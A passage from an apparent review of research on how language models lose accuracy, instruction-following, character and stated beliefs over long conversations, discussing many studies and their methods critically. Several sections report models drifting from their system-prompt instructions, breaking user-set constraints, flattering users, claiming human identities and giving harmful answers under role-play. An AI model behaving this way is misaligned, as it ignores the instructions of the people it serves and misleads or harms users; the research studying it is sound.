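| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 → 25 | 76 → 34 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 |

In code, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4 Flash each lost only three points, and both stayed at 85% or above in every version of the test. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in coding through conversation may explain these small losses. If so, training can remove much of the loss on one kind of task, but won't necessarily reduce it on others.

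The database scores may be misleading. Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 examples, although they differ widely in strength. On tool commands, the small Llama model beat all the others. When Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on conversations of this kind, its database score rose from 42% to 64%, so the pieces usually contained enough information to solve the task. The untrained models may share a habit that this test penalises, perhaps in how they present a final answer. These two columns are therefore a poor guide to which model handles conversation best, and they inflate the 36-point average.

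Losses are smaller in question answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The questions require several linked facts, such as who voices a cartoon character and what else that person created. When the models answered from memory, they lost 17% of their score if a question was spread over several turns. When software first searched a collection of documents for them, the loss was 11.7% if the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% if it used only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%.

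Some of that loss comes from search rather than from the model's memory or its earlier replies. Search software that matches words can miss the right document when a casual rewording removes the key term, even if all the clues arrive in one message. Handa and Azad call such failures "lost in translation". In other cases, the search found the evidence over several turns, but the model failed to combine it.

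### When users change their minds

The user in a sharded conversation only adds details, whereas real users also take things back. To test the effect of this, Chen and colleagues inserted two extra user messages into their conversations. When the user only asked about a detail already given, such as why the number of bags mattered in a problem about the cost of onions, accuracy fell 4.4 points below that of an ordinary sharded conversation, even though the task had not changed. It fell 5.6 points when the user proposed a change and then accepted it, and 8.1 points when the user proposed the same change and then rejected it.

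Models often used a change that the user had suggested and then rejected. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus, then withdrew it. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 and said that Jairus earned $8 more, when the correct difference was $6. Across ten models, the rejected content appeared in 60% of the new errors that followed a rejection. Much of this confusion also occurs without several turns. Putting the task, the proposal and the rejection into a single message lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with stating the task alone.

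Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, studied larger changes. They took a task from an ordinary benchmark, made it the user's final request, and invented earlier turns that could lead up to it. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. The final request matches the original task, so the original answer key still applies.

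After six changes to the task (two added details, two revisions and two switches to a related task), GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 80.5% in maths and from 80% to 71% in database queries. Switching tasks caused most of the drop. Two switches alone lowered the maths score to 87.5%, while two added details alone lowered it to 96%.

That last result seems inconsistent with the losses in ordinary sharded conversations. GPT-5.5 lost three points in Tack and colleagues' test, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 in Chen and colleagues' test, even though both teams took their maths problems from the same collection and used simulated users who only added details. The most likely reason is that the two teams divided the problems differently. The users in Tack and colleagues' test open with the task and at least one detail, then supply the rest in two messages. Those in Chen and colleagues' test open with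 only a goal and then give one detail at a time, which leaves the model more to guess at the start. However, the models also differ, and neither team tested this explanation.

Some failures in these tests aren't reasoning errors. On a set of 50 real software bugs, GPT-5.1 fixed 72% in the one-shot setting and none after the six changes. Much of that drop came from a limit of 100 tool calls per turn, rather than from compounding errors. GPT-5.1 often used up its calls, mostly on searching through files. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% on the same bugs.

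### A single step or a steady decline?

These comparisons don't show whether performance falls with every turn or drops once and then levels off. Laban and colleagues tested this by splitting 31 tasks into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with the task in one piece, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 32 points to 45 with two pieces and 65 with three, then stayed between 53 and 59 with more pieces. The researchers concluded that models get lost as soon as a task takes two turns, and that splitting it further makes little difference.

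The figures for GPT-4o fit this only loosely, since going from two pieces to eight widened the gap almost as much as the first split did. The researchers also point out that they chose only tasks that could be cut into eight pieces, while most of their tasks yield three to five. Even half of an eight-piece task is complicated, which may have made the effect of the first split unusually large.

Tests that score every turn show these losses more clearly. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, had six older models write a function and then respond to seven follow-up requests, such as rejecting invalid input or adding a cache. They reran the original tests after every turn. Over the eight turns, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had once worked, depending on the model.

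Most of the accuracy loss came early. GPT-4o's code passed 90.2% of the original tests in the first turn, 79.9% in the second, and 75.9% in the third. Its pass rate then barely changed for four turns and ended at 72.4%. If every later turn had reduced the pass rate by the same proportion as the second, it would have ended at 39%. Qwen3-32B's pass rate fell from 72.7% to 49.5% by the third turn, recovered to 66.5% by the sixth, and ended at 57.9%.

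The early losses may be due more to the content of the requests than to their position. The order was the same in every conversation, and the user's second and third requests were for the function to reject invalid input and then to accept numbers written as text. Either change can easily break a function that worked. When Ma and colleagues examined 384 failures, the most common fault was a new check that rejected input the function used to accept. Conflicts between new code and earlier requirements accounted for 56% of failures, and forgetting an earlier requirement for 21%. A difficult request can evidently do harm late in a conversation too, since Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 points in the last turn, when the user asked for a faster algorithm.

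Accuracy does decline gradually when each new turn adds something to keep track of. Chen and colleagues inserted up to four rejected proposals into the same conversation, each giving a different value for the same detail. The first did the most damage on average, but accuracy kept falling, and after four rejections it was 20.8 points below that of an ordinary sharded conversation. Four rounds of harmless questions, which added just as many messages, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. About one point per message may therefore be due to the extra conversation, and the rest to the growing number of values the model should ignore. Tack and colleagues likewise found that maths accuracy fell gradually as they added more changes of any one kind, and that task switches caused the steepest decline.

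Longer conversations don't always lose more accuracy. One set of questions used by Handa and Azad is grouped by whether they need two, three or four linked facts, and questions that need more facts produce longer conversations. With a search over all the user's messages, the relative losses in accuracy were about 16%, 7% and 12%, respectively. These results don't suggest that accuracy falls by a fixed amount with each turn, though the evidence is weak because the questions differ between the groups.

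The best evidence on conversations started by real people comes from medicine. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected threads from a Reddit forum where patients ask verified health professionals questions. They gave five models the patients' questions from 238 threads, one question at a time, and had GPT-4o score each reply against the professional's answer. By the third question, GPT-5's score had dropped from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 72.3 to 47.3. The weaker models' scores started lower and dropped less.

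These drops are hard to attribute to the models alone. The patients wrote their follow-up questions in response to a professional's advice, and the model may have given different advice. The later questions may also be harder.

Munnangi and Savage also report that a wrong reply was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after another wrong reply as after an acceptable one, depending on the model. Compounding would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard threads. Suppose that a model errs in 5% of replies in half the threads and in 35% in the other half, and that its errors never influence one another. A thread with an error is probably a hard one, so the chance that the next reply is wrong is 31% after an error, compared with 17% after an acceptable reply. The ratio is 1.8, close to the lowest that Munnangi and Savage found.

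## How much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies?

The pattern in the medical threads doesn't show whether an earlier wrong reply caused a later one. To find out, researchers take a finished conversation, change the model's earlier replies, and have the model answer again.

### Separating the possible causes

Suppose a model working on the problem about Jay's snowballs answers "three hours" before the user says that some of the snowballs melt, and gives the same answer afterwards. The model may be sticking to its earlier reply, it may lack some information, or it may have misread the user, for example by treating the remark about melting as background rather than a reason to recalculate.

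Missing information can explain the first "three hours" but not the second, because the model has every piece by the last turn of a sharded conversation. The pieces are not hard to understand either, since models did almost as well when given all of them in one list.

A replay helps separate the other two causes. The researchers keep the user's five messages word for word, replace the model's early replies with neutral text, and ask for the final answer again. If the model now answers five hours, its old replies probably contributed to the mistake. If it still answers three, the mistake didn't depend on them, and the cause may be how the model reads a request that arrives in pieces. Because answers vary from run to run, this test requires many conversations and, ideally, unchanged replays for comparison.

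### Deleting every earlier reply

Li and colleagues ran this test on 2,973 sharded conversations from five models. They replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again. The mean score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, a gain of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1). The same models had scored about 18.6 points lower on average in sharded conversations than in the one-shot setting, so the edit recovered roughly a seventh of the loss.

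This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Of the 1,924 conversations marked right or wrong, 595 had originally failed, and the edit rescued 303 of them (50.9%). It also spoiled 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded (14.7%). The net gain was only 108 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points, because there were over twice as many successes to spoil as failures to rescue.

Scores rose by 22.3 points when the model had to issue commands to software tools but fell by 13.3 points when it had to write code. The fall probably happened because earlier replies in a coding conversation contain a program the model can extend, and without them it must write the whole program in the last turn. The gain on tool commands may partly reflect the scoring, which counts only the final reply and requires it to contain every command the task needs. A model may omit commands it has already issued,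 but it has issued none when its earlier replies contain only "Acknowledged". Li and colleagues did not test the scoring explanation.

Models differed too. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points from the edit, while the other four gained about 7 on average.

Replacing a long explanation with one word also shortens the context, which might raise scores by itself. Li and colleagues tested this on 264 conversations by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones, so the content of the replies seems to matter more than their length.

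Some of the rescues and failures would have happened without any edit, because a rerun can turn out differently by chance. Across a full set of conversations, good and bad luck should roughly cancel, so chance is unlikely to have produced the average gain. The figures of 50.9% and 14.7% are less reliable because each counts changes in only one direction, including those due to chance.

### Changing one reply at a time

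Deleting all of the model's earlier replies doesn't show which one caused the loss, so Li and colleagues also replaced single replies, a method they call Turn Surgery. They kept everything before the chosen reply, replaced that reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write all the later replies again in response to the recorded user messages.

For this test, the researchers used only conversations that had gone wrong. On tasks marked right or wrong, this meant the model had succeeded in the one-shot setting but failed in the sharded conversation. On the other tasks, its score had dropped by at least 10 points. This left 977 conversations, and the researchers chose 237 of them, spread across models and tasks. At least one edit raised the final score in 63.7% of the 237. At least one edit turned failure into success in 48.4% of the 157 conversations marked right or wrong.

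The selection inflates these figures in two ways. A conversation marked wrong can only stay wrong or improve, so luck can only help. Each conversation also had about six chances, since the researchers made 1,440 valid edits in total. If every edit had a 15% chance of coming out right by luck, 62% of conversations would have at least one success in six tries. Averaged over conversations, only 31.5% of the edits helped, while 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% lowered the score.

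To see how much of the gain came from luck, Li and colleagues took 40 of the failed conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B, and compared each edit with a rerun that kept the original reply. The edited versions scored 8.5 points higher on average. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited rerun and 35 did worse. The corresponding gain for all 237 conversations, measured against the original failures, was 14.8 points. The two groups of conversations differ, so the difference between these gains is only a rough guide to the role of chance.

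In the same 40 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies raised the score by 35.8 points over an unedited rerun. Editing a single reply may help less because the other replies still contain the error, or because the model repeats the error when it rewrites the later ones. The 35.8-point gain doesn't represent conversations in general, because the sample leaves out those in which the model's earlier replies led it to the right answer.

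The position of the edited reply mattered little, though earlier edits had a slight tendency to help more. This fits the bound for policy-induced shift, which weights every turn equally when only the final reply counts, as is the case here.

### Evidence from real conversations

People often change the subject or ask for improvements, which the simulated users in sharded conversations don't do. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real chats of 5 to 10 turns. Four models answered each user message after the first, with and without the earlier replies, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

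Removing earlier replies made the answers modestly worse overall, but those replies came from the chat logs, not from the models being tested. When the replies were the models' own, GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model did better without them, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with them. The differences were modest partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense on their own, where earlier replies can neither help nor harm much. On 103 sharded maths problems, where every message bears on the same answer, removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

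Huang and colleagues also looked for what they call context pollution, in which a model wrongly carries something over from an earlier reply. In one chat, a user asked for code that grouped data using a method called UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting from UMAP, which introduced a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 found pollution in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies (14.3%), and the researchers confirmed a sample by hand.

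They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the judge found no pollution in any of the 96 retested cases. That result is weaker than it looks because a model can't wrongly reuse an old setting that has been removed. The replacement would therefore remove this kind of error even if the new answer were wrong for another reason. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", which suggests that it treated the planted passages as its own.

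### How the estimates fit together

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the highest estimate in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer and asked GPT-4o to name the cause. GPT-4o attributed the error to the model's own earlier replies in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the model tested and the task.

This figure covers only failures on problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time in the one-shot setting, which excludes many failures caused by the difficulty of the problem. GPT-4o could attribute a failure to an earlier error, an earlier reply that was correct but misleading, or a fault in the last turn, but not to an unclear user message. The researchers didn't replay the conversations, so it is unknown how many would have succeeded with different replies.

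In the same study, GPT-4o rated how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. The ratings were about as high in conversations that ended badly as in those that ended well. The models built on their previous reply whether or not it was sound, which helps explain why deleting earlier replies has mixed effects.

In contrast, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, measured the effect of deleting the model's earlier replies on successes and failures together. In their test, the user is thinking of an object or moment in a short video and gives clues one at a time, such as "It collides with something blue." All the video frames stay in the context. Deleting the earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. By a rough calculation from their scores, this closed 27% to 77% of the gap with the one-shot setting.

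That share is much larger than in the study by Li and colleagues, most likely because the earlier replies in this task were mainly guesses made before all the clues had arrived. Deleting a guess does little harm to the model's performance, unlike deleting half a program, which can do a lot.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all replies replaced | 2,973 conversations, good and bad | change in mean score | +2.7 points |
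| Li and colleagues, one reply replaced | 237 conversations that went wrong | share with a helpful edit | 63.7% |
| Suresh and colleagues | 3,218 video questions per model | change in accuracy | +2.4 to +12.1 points |
| Huang and colleagues | 729 replies in real chats | share with a wrong carry-over | 14.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | failures on problems the model can usually solve | share blamed on earlier replies | 70–90% |

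Deleting a model's earlier replies may improve results only slightly, even if those replies contributed to most of the failures. For example, if 70 of 100 conversations succeed and 30 fail, earlier replies might have contributed to 22 of the failures. Deleting the replies might rescue only 15 of those 22, because the other seven had further causes, and spoil 10 of the successes, which relied on good earlier work. Earlier replies would then have contributed to 73% of the failures, but deleting them would raise the success rate by only 5 points. The 5-point gain is the relevant figure for deciding whether to erase a model's replies, while the 73% is a better guide to how much the model could gain by keeping its good replies and dropping the bad ones.

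### How a wrong answer persists

Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for the effect of past errors in their running-total task. Their explanation is that models learn to predict likely text, and another error is likely after a history full of errors.

The video questions show a similar pattern with less artificial errors. On average, the 18 models changed a wrong answer in the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once. That rate fell to 44.4% after two turns with the same wrong answer, 32.9% after three, and 23.5% after four or more. Repeating an answer may have made the models less likely to change it, but hard questions would also produce long runs of wrong answers, as Suresh and colleagues note.

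In a test of six models, planting wrong answers in the earlier replies while keeping the question the same lowered accuracy in all six. It fell from 44.6% to 15.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B but only from 48.2% to 46.0% for GPT-4.1. In a smaller test with three models, padding the history with reasoning that named no answer did no clear harm. Naming a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 6 to 25 points compared with a neutral "Noted", although the smallest of these drops could be due to chance. An AI tutor that reasons aloud may therefore do less damage than one that gives an answer too soon.

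In another experiment, the same researchers greyed out either the frames that contained the evidence or the same number of other frames. In the one-shot setting, losing the evidence lowered scores by 15.0 points more than losing other frames. In the conversations, where the models' own guesses were in the context, the difference was only 5.7 points, so the answers depended less on the video. Deleting the model's replies brought the difference back up to 13.7 points.

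In multiple-choice tests, models also repeat errors from earlier in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open models hard science questions after a conversation containing wrong answers from the user or the assistant. Over 75% of the models' wrong answers matched an error already in the context. Some would match by chance, since a random wrong choice among four options has a one-in-three chance of matching a single earlier error, and more if the conversation contains several different errors. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

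Reasoning before answering prevented self-conditioning in the running-total task, but it can fail to do so when a model rereads its own longer work. Cheng and colleagues had models revise their solutions with the previous attempt in the context, and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B got worse over repeated revisions.

The video results are mixed on whether reasoning helps a model abandon a bad answer. The two reasoning systems, o3 and Grok-4.3, lost the least accuracy of the 18 models when the clues arrived over several turns. But when a new clue ruled out their previous answer, they still repeated it 22.4% and 20.7% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, did so only 14.7% of the time. Reasoning probably helps, but it isn't always necessary or sufficient.

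### Misunderstood users

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the main problem is a gap between what users mean and how models interpret what they say. A model trained to be helpful can reasonably answer an incomplete request as a typical user would want. If the user then adds another detail without objecting, the model may treat its answer as accepted. This is a sensible convention among people, but it is wrong in a sharded conversation because the simulated user hardly ever objects. On this view, models seem stubborn because they misinterpret the user's silence.

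They express the argument as a formula. Let C be the conversation so far, R a reply, and I one possible version of what the user wants. Then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over all the possible versions of I.

P(I | C) is the probability that the model settles on a given interpretation, and P(R | I) is the probability that it then gives a particular reply. Suppose a model understands 60% of conversations, solves 95% of the tasks it understands, and never solves one it has misunderstood. It will succeed 57% of the time. Solving every task it understands would raise that only to 60%, while understanding every conversation would raise it to 95%. This would explain why a model that excels at complete requests can do badly in conversation.

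Their main evidence comes from a "mediator", a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. With it, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 53.6 to 73.9, compared with 86.9 in the one-shot setting. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode rose from 60.8 to 81.9, compared with 94.7. Software that only retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score to just 56.5, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

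But the mediator also removes the assistant's earlier replies from the assistant's input. The gain could therefore come from a clearer request, a clean history, or both. The formula can't separate these explanations, because it assumes that the conversation has no further influence on the reply once the user's intent is clear. The experiments with planted errors contradict that assumption. Cheng and colleagues gave their models complete problems and still saw accuracy fall after a wrong draft.

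Liu and colleagues' mediator closes much of the gap using only the transcript and some general rules, which undermines their claim that the gap is a lack of information in the conversation. They also argue that better models can't escape the problem because the relative loss is about the same for all models, but in their coding tests GPT-5.2 lost 53% of its one-shot score and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 20%.

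A more modest version of their account holds up well. In the video study, the researchers had the user send six turns of filler, such as "Let me get my thoughts in order first", and then the full request. Four of the six models scored within two points of their one-shot accuracy, and the other two fell short by about three and five points. So several turns do little harm when the request arrives whole. In the large test by Li and colleagues, most of the loss remained after they deleted every earlier reply. Some of the remaining loss may come from misreading a request that arrives in pieces, but some must come from losing the useful work in those replies.

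The two explanations also overlap. A user's remark about melting snowballs can look like agreement only if the model has already proposed an answer. Deleting "three hours" removes both the error and the false impression of agreement, so a successful replay doesn't show which one misled the model.

### The user who cannot react

The main limit of replay is that the user's messages stay the same whatever the model says. Li and colleagues therefore measure how an earlier reply affects the final one through the model's context, but not any effect it would have by changing what the user writes.

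Ignoring how users react to earlier replies could make those replies look more or less harmful than they are. Deleting the tutor's false rule from the algebra lesson leaves the student's x² + 9 in place, so the model may fail again, and the researcher may conclude that the tutor's reply did little harm. Sharded conversations could overstate the harm, because the simulated user rarely questions a bad answer, while a real student might question it before it spread.

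Replay can also produce conversations that make no sense. In the real chats, 33.1% of the later user messages referred back to something without saying what to change, as in "Reflect on your response". If the response now reads "Acknowledged", the model has nothing to reflect on. This is less of a problem in sharded conversations because most of the user's messages state facts about the task.

Suresh and colleagues partly addressed the problem with a simulated user who reacted to the model's guesses. After a wrong guess, the user picked a true clue that ruled it out, if one was available. On 150 questions, three models still scored 10 to 23 points below their one-shot accuracy. Deleting the models' replies before the final answer raised accuracy by 7 to 15 points, so the replies lowered accuracy even when the user steered the model away from its mistakes. However, the user knew the right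 answer throughout, so the model could never convince it of a wrong one.

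## Do a model's character and stated beliefs change during long conversations?

Most of the tests so far scored answers as right or wrong, but a long conversation can also change a model in ways that such scores don't measure. These gradual changes are called drift. A model can drift in character, as when a patient tutor becomes curt; in stated beliefs, as when a model that opposed a policy ends up supporting it; or in obedience to instructions, as when a chatbot told to reply in French slips into English.

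Researchers measure changes in obedience, beliefs and character by asking the model the same question at the start of a conversation and again later. Because the question and its answer could influence the rest of the conversation, researchers often ask it in a copy of the conversation, which they then discard. To test whether the model still obeys an instruction to answer in French, a program can check the language of the answer. To test beliefs, researchers ask for an opinion or offer a choice of actions that implies one. Character is harder to score. *SPASM* (2026) converts answers about a character's worries, feelings and goals into lists of numbers and measures their distance from the answers given before the conversation began. Other studies have a second model rate the answers, or examine the model's internal activity.

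### Obedience to the opening instructions

Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, a message at the start of the context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one might be told to sound joyful and the other to speak French. To test a model at each round, the researchers replaced the incoming message with a question, such as what it does in London as a tourist. Over 200 conversations, the models' obedience to their own prompts fell significantly within the eight rounds. The models also began to follow their partner's instruction, which they had never seen, presumably because the context had filled with messages that followed it.

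Li and colleagues suspect that attention is partly why models follow the system prompt less closely as a conversation goes on. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it writes the next one. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention that went to the system prompt stayed almost level within each reply and dropped between turns. This shows only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together. However, increasing Llama 2 70B's attention to the system prompt made it follow the prompt more closely, which supports the explanation.

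Forgetting is a poor explanation for why newer models drift during long conversations. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) asked seven models to write research proposals within five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget. Over six turns, the user either just said "Continue" or kept asking for more novelty, a stronger design or an extra component. Proposals written under those demands scored about 0.3 points lower on a 0 to 4 scale of respect for the constraints than proposals written after "Continue", so the content of the requests mattered as well as the number of turns.

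The models could still restate the constraints almost perfectly when asked, but GPT-5.4 stretched or broke at least one in 7.9% of the conversations with demands, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 93.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 judged these conversations and classed most of the failures as stretches. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%, so the ranking at the top is more reliable than the rates.

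### Why drift may level off

In the same experiment, the models stopped getting worse at respecting the constraints after the second turn, but their proposals kept getting more complicated. A simple formula shows how drift can level off in one respect and continue in another. Let xₜ be the distance from the starting behaviour after t turns, with x₀ = 0. Each turn adds a push c, and the model undoes a share k of the distance it has already drifted:

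xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₜ + c.

If k is between 0 and 1, the pull back grows with the distance x until it cancels the push c. This happens when kx = c, so drift levels off at c/k. Without any pull, k is 0 and the distance grows by c every turn. If the model's drifted replies make it drift further, k is negative and the growth accelerates. The table shows all three cases for c = 2.

| Effect of earlier drift | Turn 2 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 40 |
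|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model undoes 20% of it each turn (k = 0.2) | 3.6 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| none (k = 0) | 4.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| it grows by 5% each turn (k = −0.05) | 4.1 | 11.1 | 25.2 | 241.6 |

The pull has the same effect as recovery had for the hypothetical tutors. After two turns the three cases look almost identical, so we can't use a short test to distinguish a plateau from the start of runaway growth.

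Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift normally levels off. In one of their tasks, models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points in each of eight turns, while the user pushed for a chattier style. At every turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. The difference fluctuated around a steady level for each model. It also stayed within a narrow band in simulated shopping and flight booking, where the tested models played the customers.

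The evidence from Dongre and colleagues counts against steady growth but only weakly supports a pull. When they fitted a version of the formula above to the writing task, Llama 3.1 70B had a k of 1.05. At k = 1, the next value doesn't depend on the current one. Random fluctuation around a fixed average also gives a k near 1, because an unusually high value will probably be followed by a lower one. In one condition, Llama 3.1 8B had a k of 2.44. Above 2, the formula predicts swings that grow every turn, so there is no stable level to settle at. Eight turns also provide only seven changes to fit, and a series that short tends to look as if it has a pull even when it has none.

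The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also a problem because two different models differ from the first turn. If both drifted in the same way, the distance between them would stay constant. The results are therefore compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who compared a model with its own starting behaviour and saw a decline. Eight rounds are too few to show whether that decline would have levelled off.

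Even when a model's behaviour stops changing, it can be far from where it started. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies gradually settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, they moved towards each other, but some moved more than others. For example, Claude Haiku's partners started commenting on the debate itself, as Haiku did, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

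### The Assistant Axis

Training gives a chat model a default character, usually that of a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a trace of this character in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, found it as follows:

1. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard or ghost. It also answered them as itself.
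2. As a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. The researchers averaged these over the answers in each role, leaving out answers in which the model hadn't adopted the role.
3. They subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model as itself. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they named the Assistant Axis.

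Where a later reply falls on this axis indicates how much the model is acting as its usual self. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be someone else, sometimes with a human name and life story.

Lu and colleagues then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All the tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept them near that end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away from it.

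This movement seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. If so, k in the formula would be close to 1, and a model would carry over little drift from one turn to the next. However, the analysis didn't include the model's earlier position as a possible cause, and drift could still build up through users, because they write their messages in response to earlier replies.

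In two-turn tests that assigned a role and then asked a question, models further from the assistant end gave harmful answers more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But a model far from that end isn't necessarily dangerous. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, and the demon gave more of the harmful answers.

To limit the movement, the researchers stopped the activations from falling below a typical value on the axis. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to provoke bad behaviour, and it did not lower overall scores on four tests of ability. The evidence for long conversations is a few examples that the researchers replayed with the same user messages. In one, the simulated user was withdrawing from other people, and Qwen promised to be with them forever. With the limit in place, it suggested contact with others instead. None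 of the three models was among the strongest available, and none reasoned before answering.

### Character after long coding sessions

Newer models do change character after coding, at least when the subject changes. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents. They copied each session at several points and asked an unrelated question, such as the model's favourite programming language. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. A model might reply that it has no preferences after the meaningless text, but choose Python after the real session.

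In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models became less assistant-like by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Across all 57 sessions, the shift appeared within the first tenth of the session and then shrank slightly. Text from an unrelated session caused a similar shift, which suggests that models respond quickly to the kind of text in their context rather than changing gradually. In a later test, the shift was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6. The size of the shift is uncertain because five judge models disagreed even on whether the average was positive or negative.

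These results don't contradict those of Lu and colleagues, because Lu and colleagues measured the replies about code, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. Most of the models they questioned were also reading a session that Claude had written, so the test shows how models respond to another model's style, not whether their own replies would change them.

### Real chats that went wrong after the first reply

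*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models against a code of conduct for chatbots. (This is a different team from the one that studied context pollution.) Among other things, the code forbids chatbots to flatter users, invent a human life for themselves, or pose as a replacement for human company. Most of the benchmark covers only replies to an opening message, but one part uses 229 real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns. The researchers selected conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the code and a later one broke it.

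At every turn, 16 models read the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies on 728 checks, each covering one rule in one conversation. Grok 4.7 did best, failing 20.1% of the checks, compared with 13.8% for opening messages. GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%, compared with 19.2% for opening messages.

These increases don't show that the models behaved worse as the conversations went on. A model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule, so longer conversations gave it more chances to fail. If Grok 4.7 had a 13.8% chance of failing in each of two independent replies, it would fail 26% of the checks, more than it did. Real replies aren't independent, and the two sets of checks differ, but the failure rates could have risen without any drift.

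The selected cases don't show drift in ChatGPT either. If it had a constant 10% chance of breaking the code in each reply, about 17% of three-turn conversations would still have a clean first reply and a later violation. Huang and colleagues left out conversations that stayed clean, so their sample can't show how common such failures are.

The test is more useful for comparing models. Their ranking was broadly similar to the one for opening messages, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th. Both flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in these conversations, which a test of first replies would not have shown.

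### Beliefs before and after a discussion

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on an issue, gave them a task that added text to the context, and then asked again. They also had the models choose between actions that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. In some tasks, two models debated for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer a risky request. In others, a model read long political texts or researched political topics online. The table shows how often the second answer differed from the first.

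| Model | Debate: opinion | Debate: action | Reading: opinion | Reading: action | Research: opinion | Research: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |

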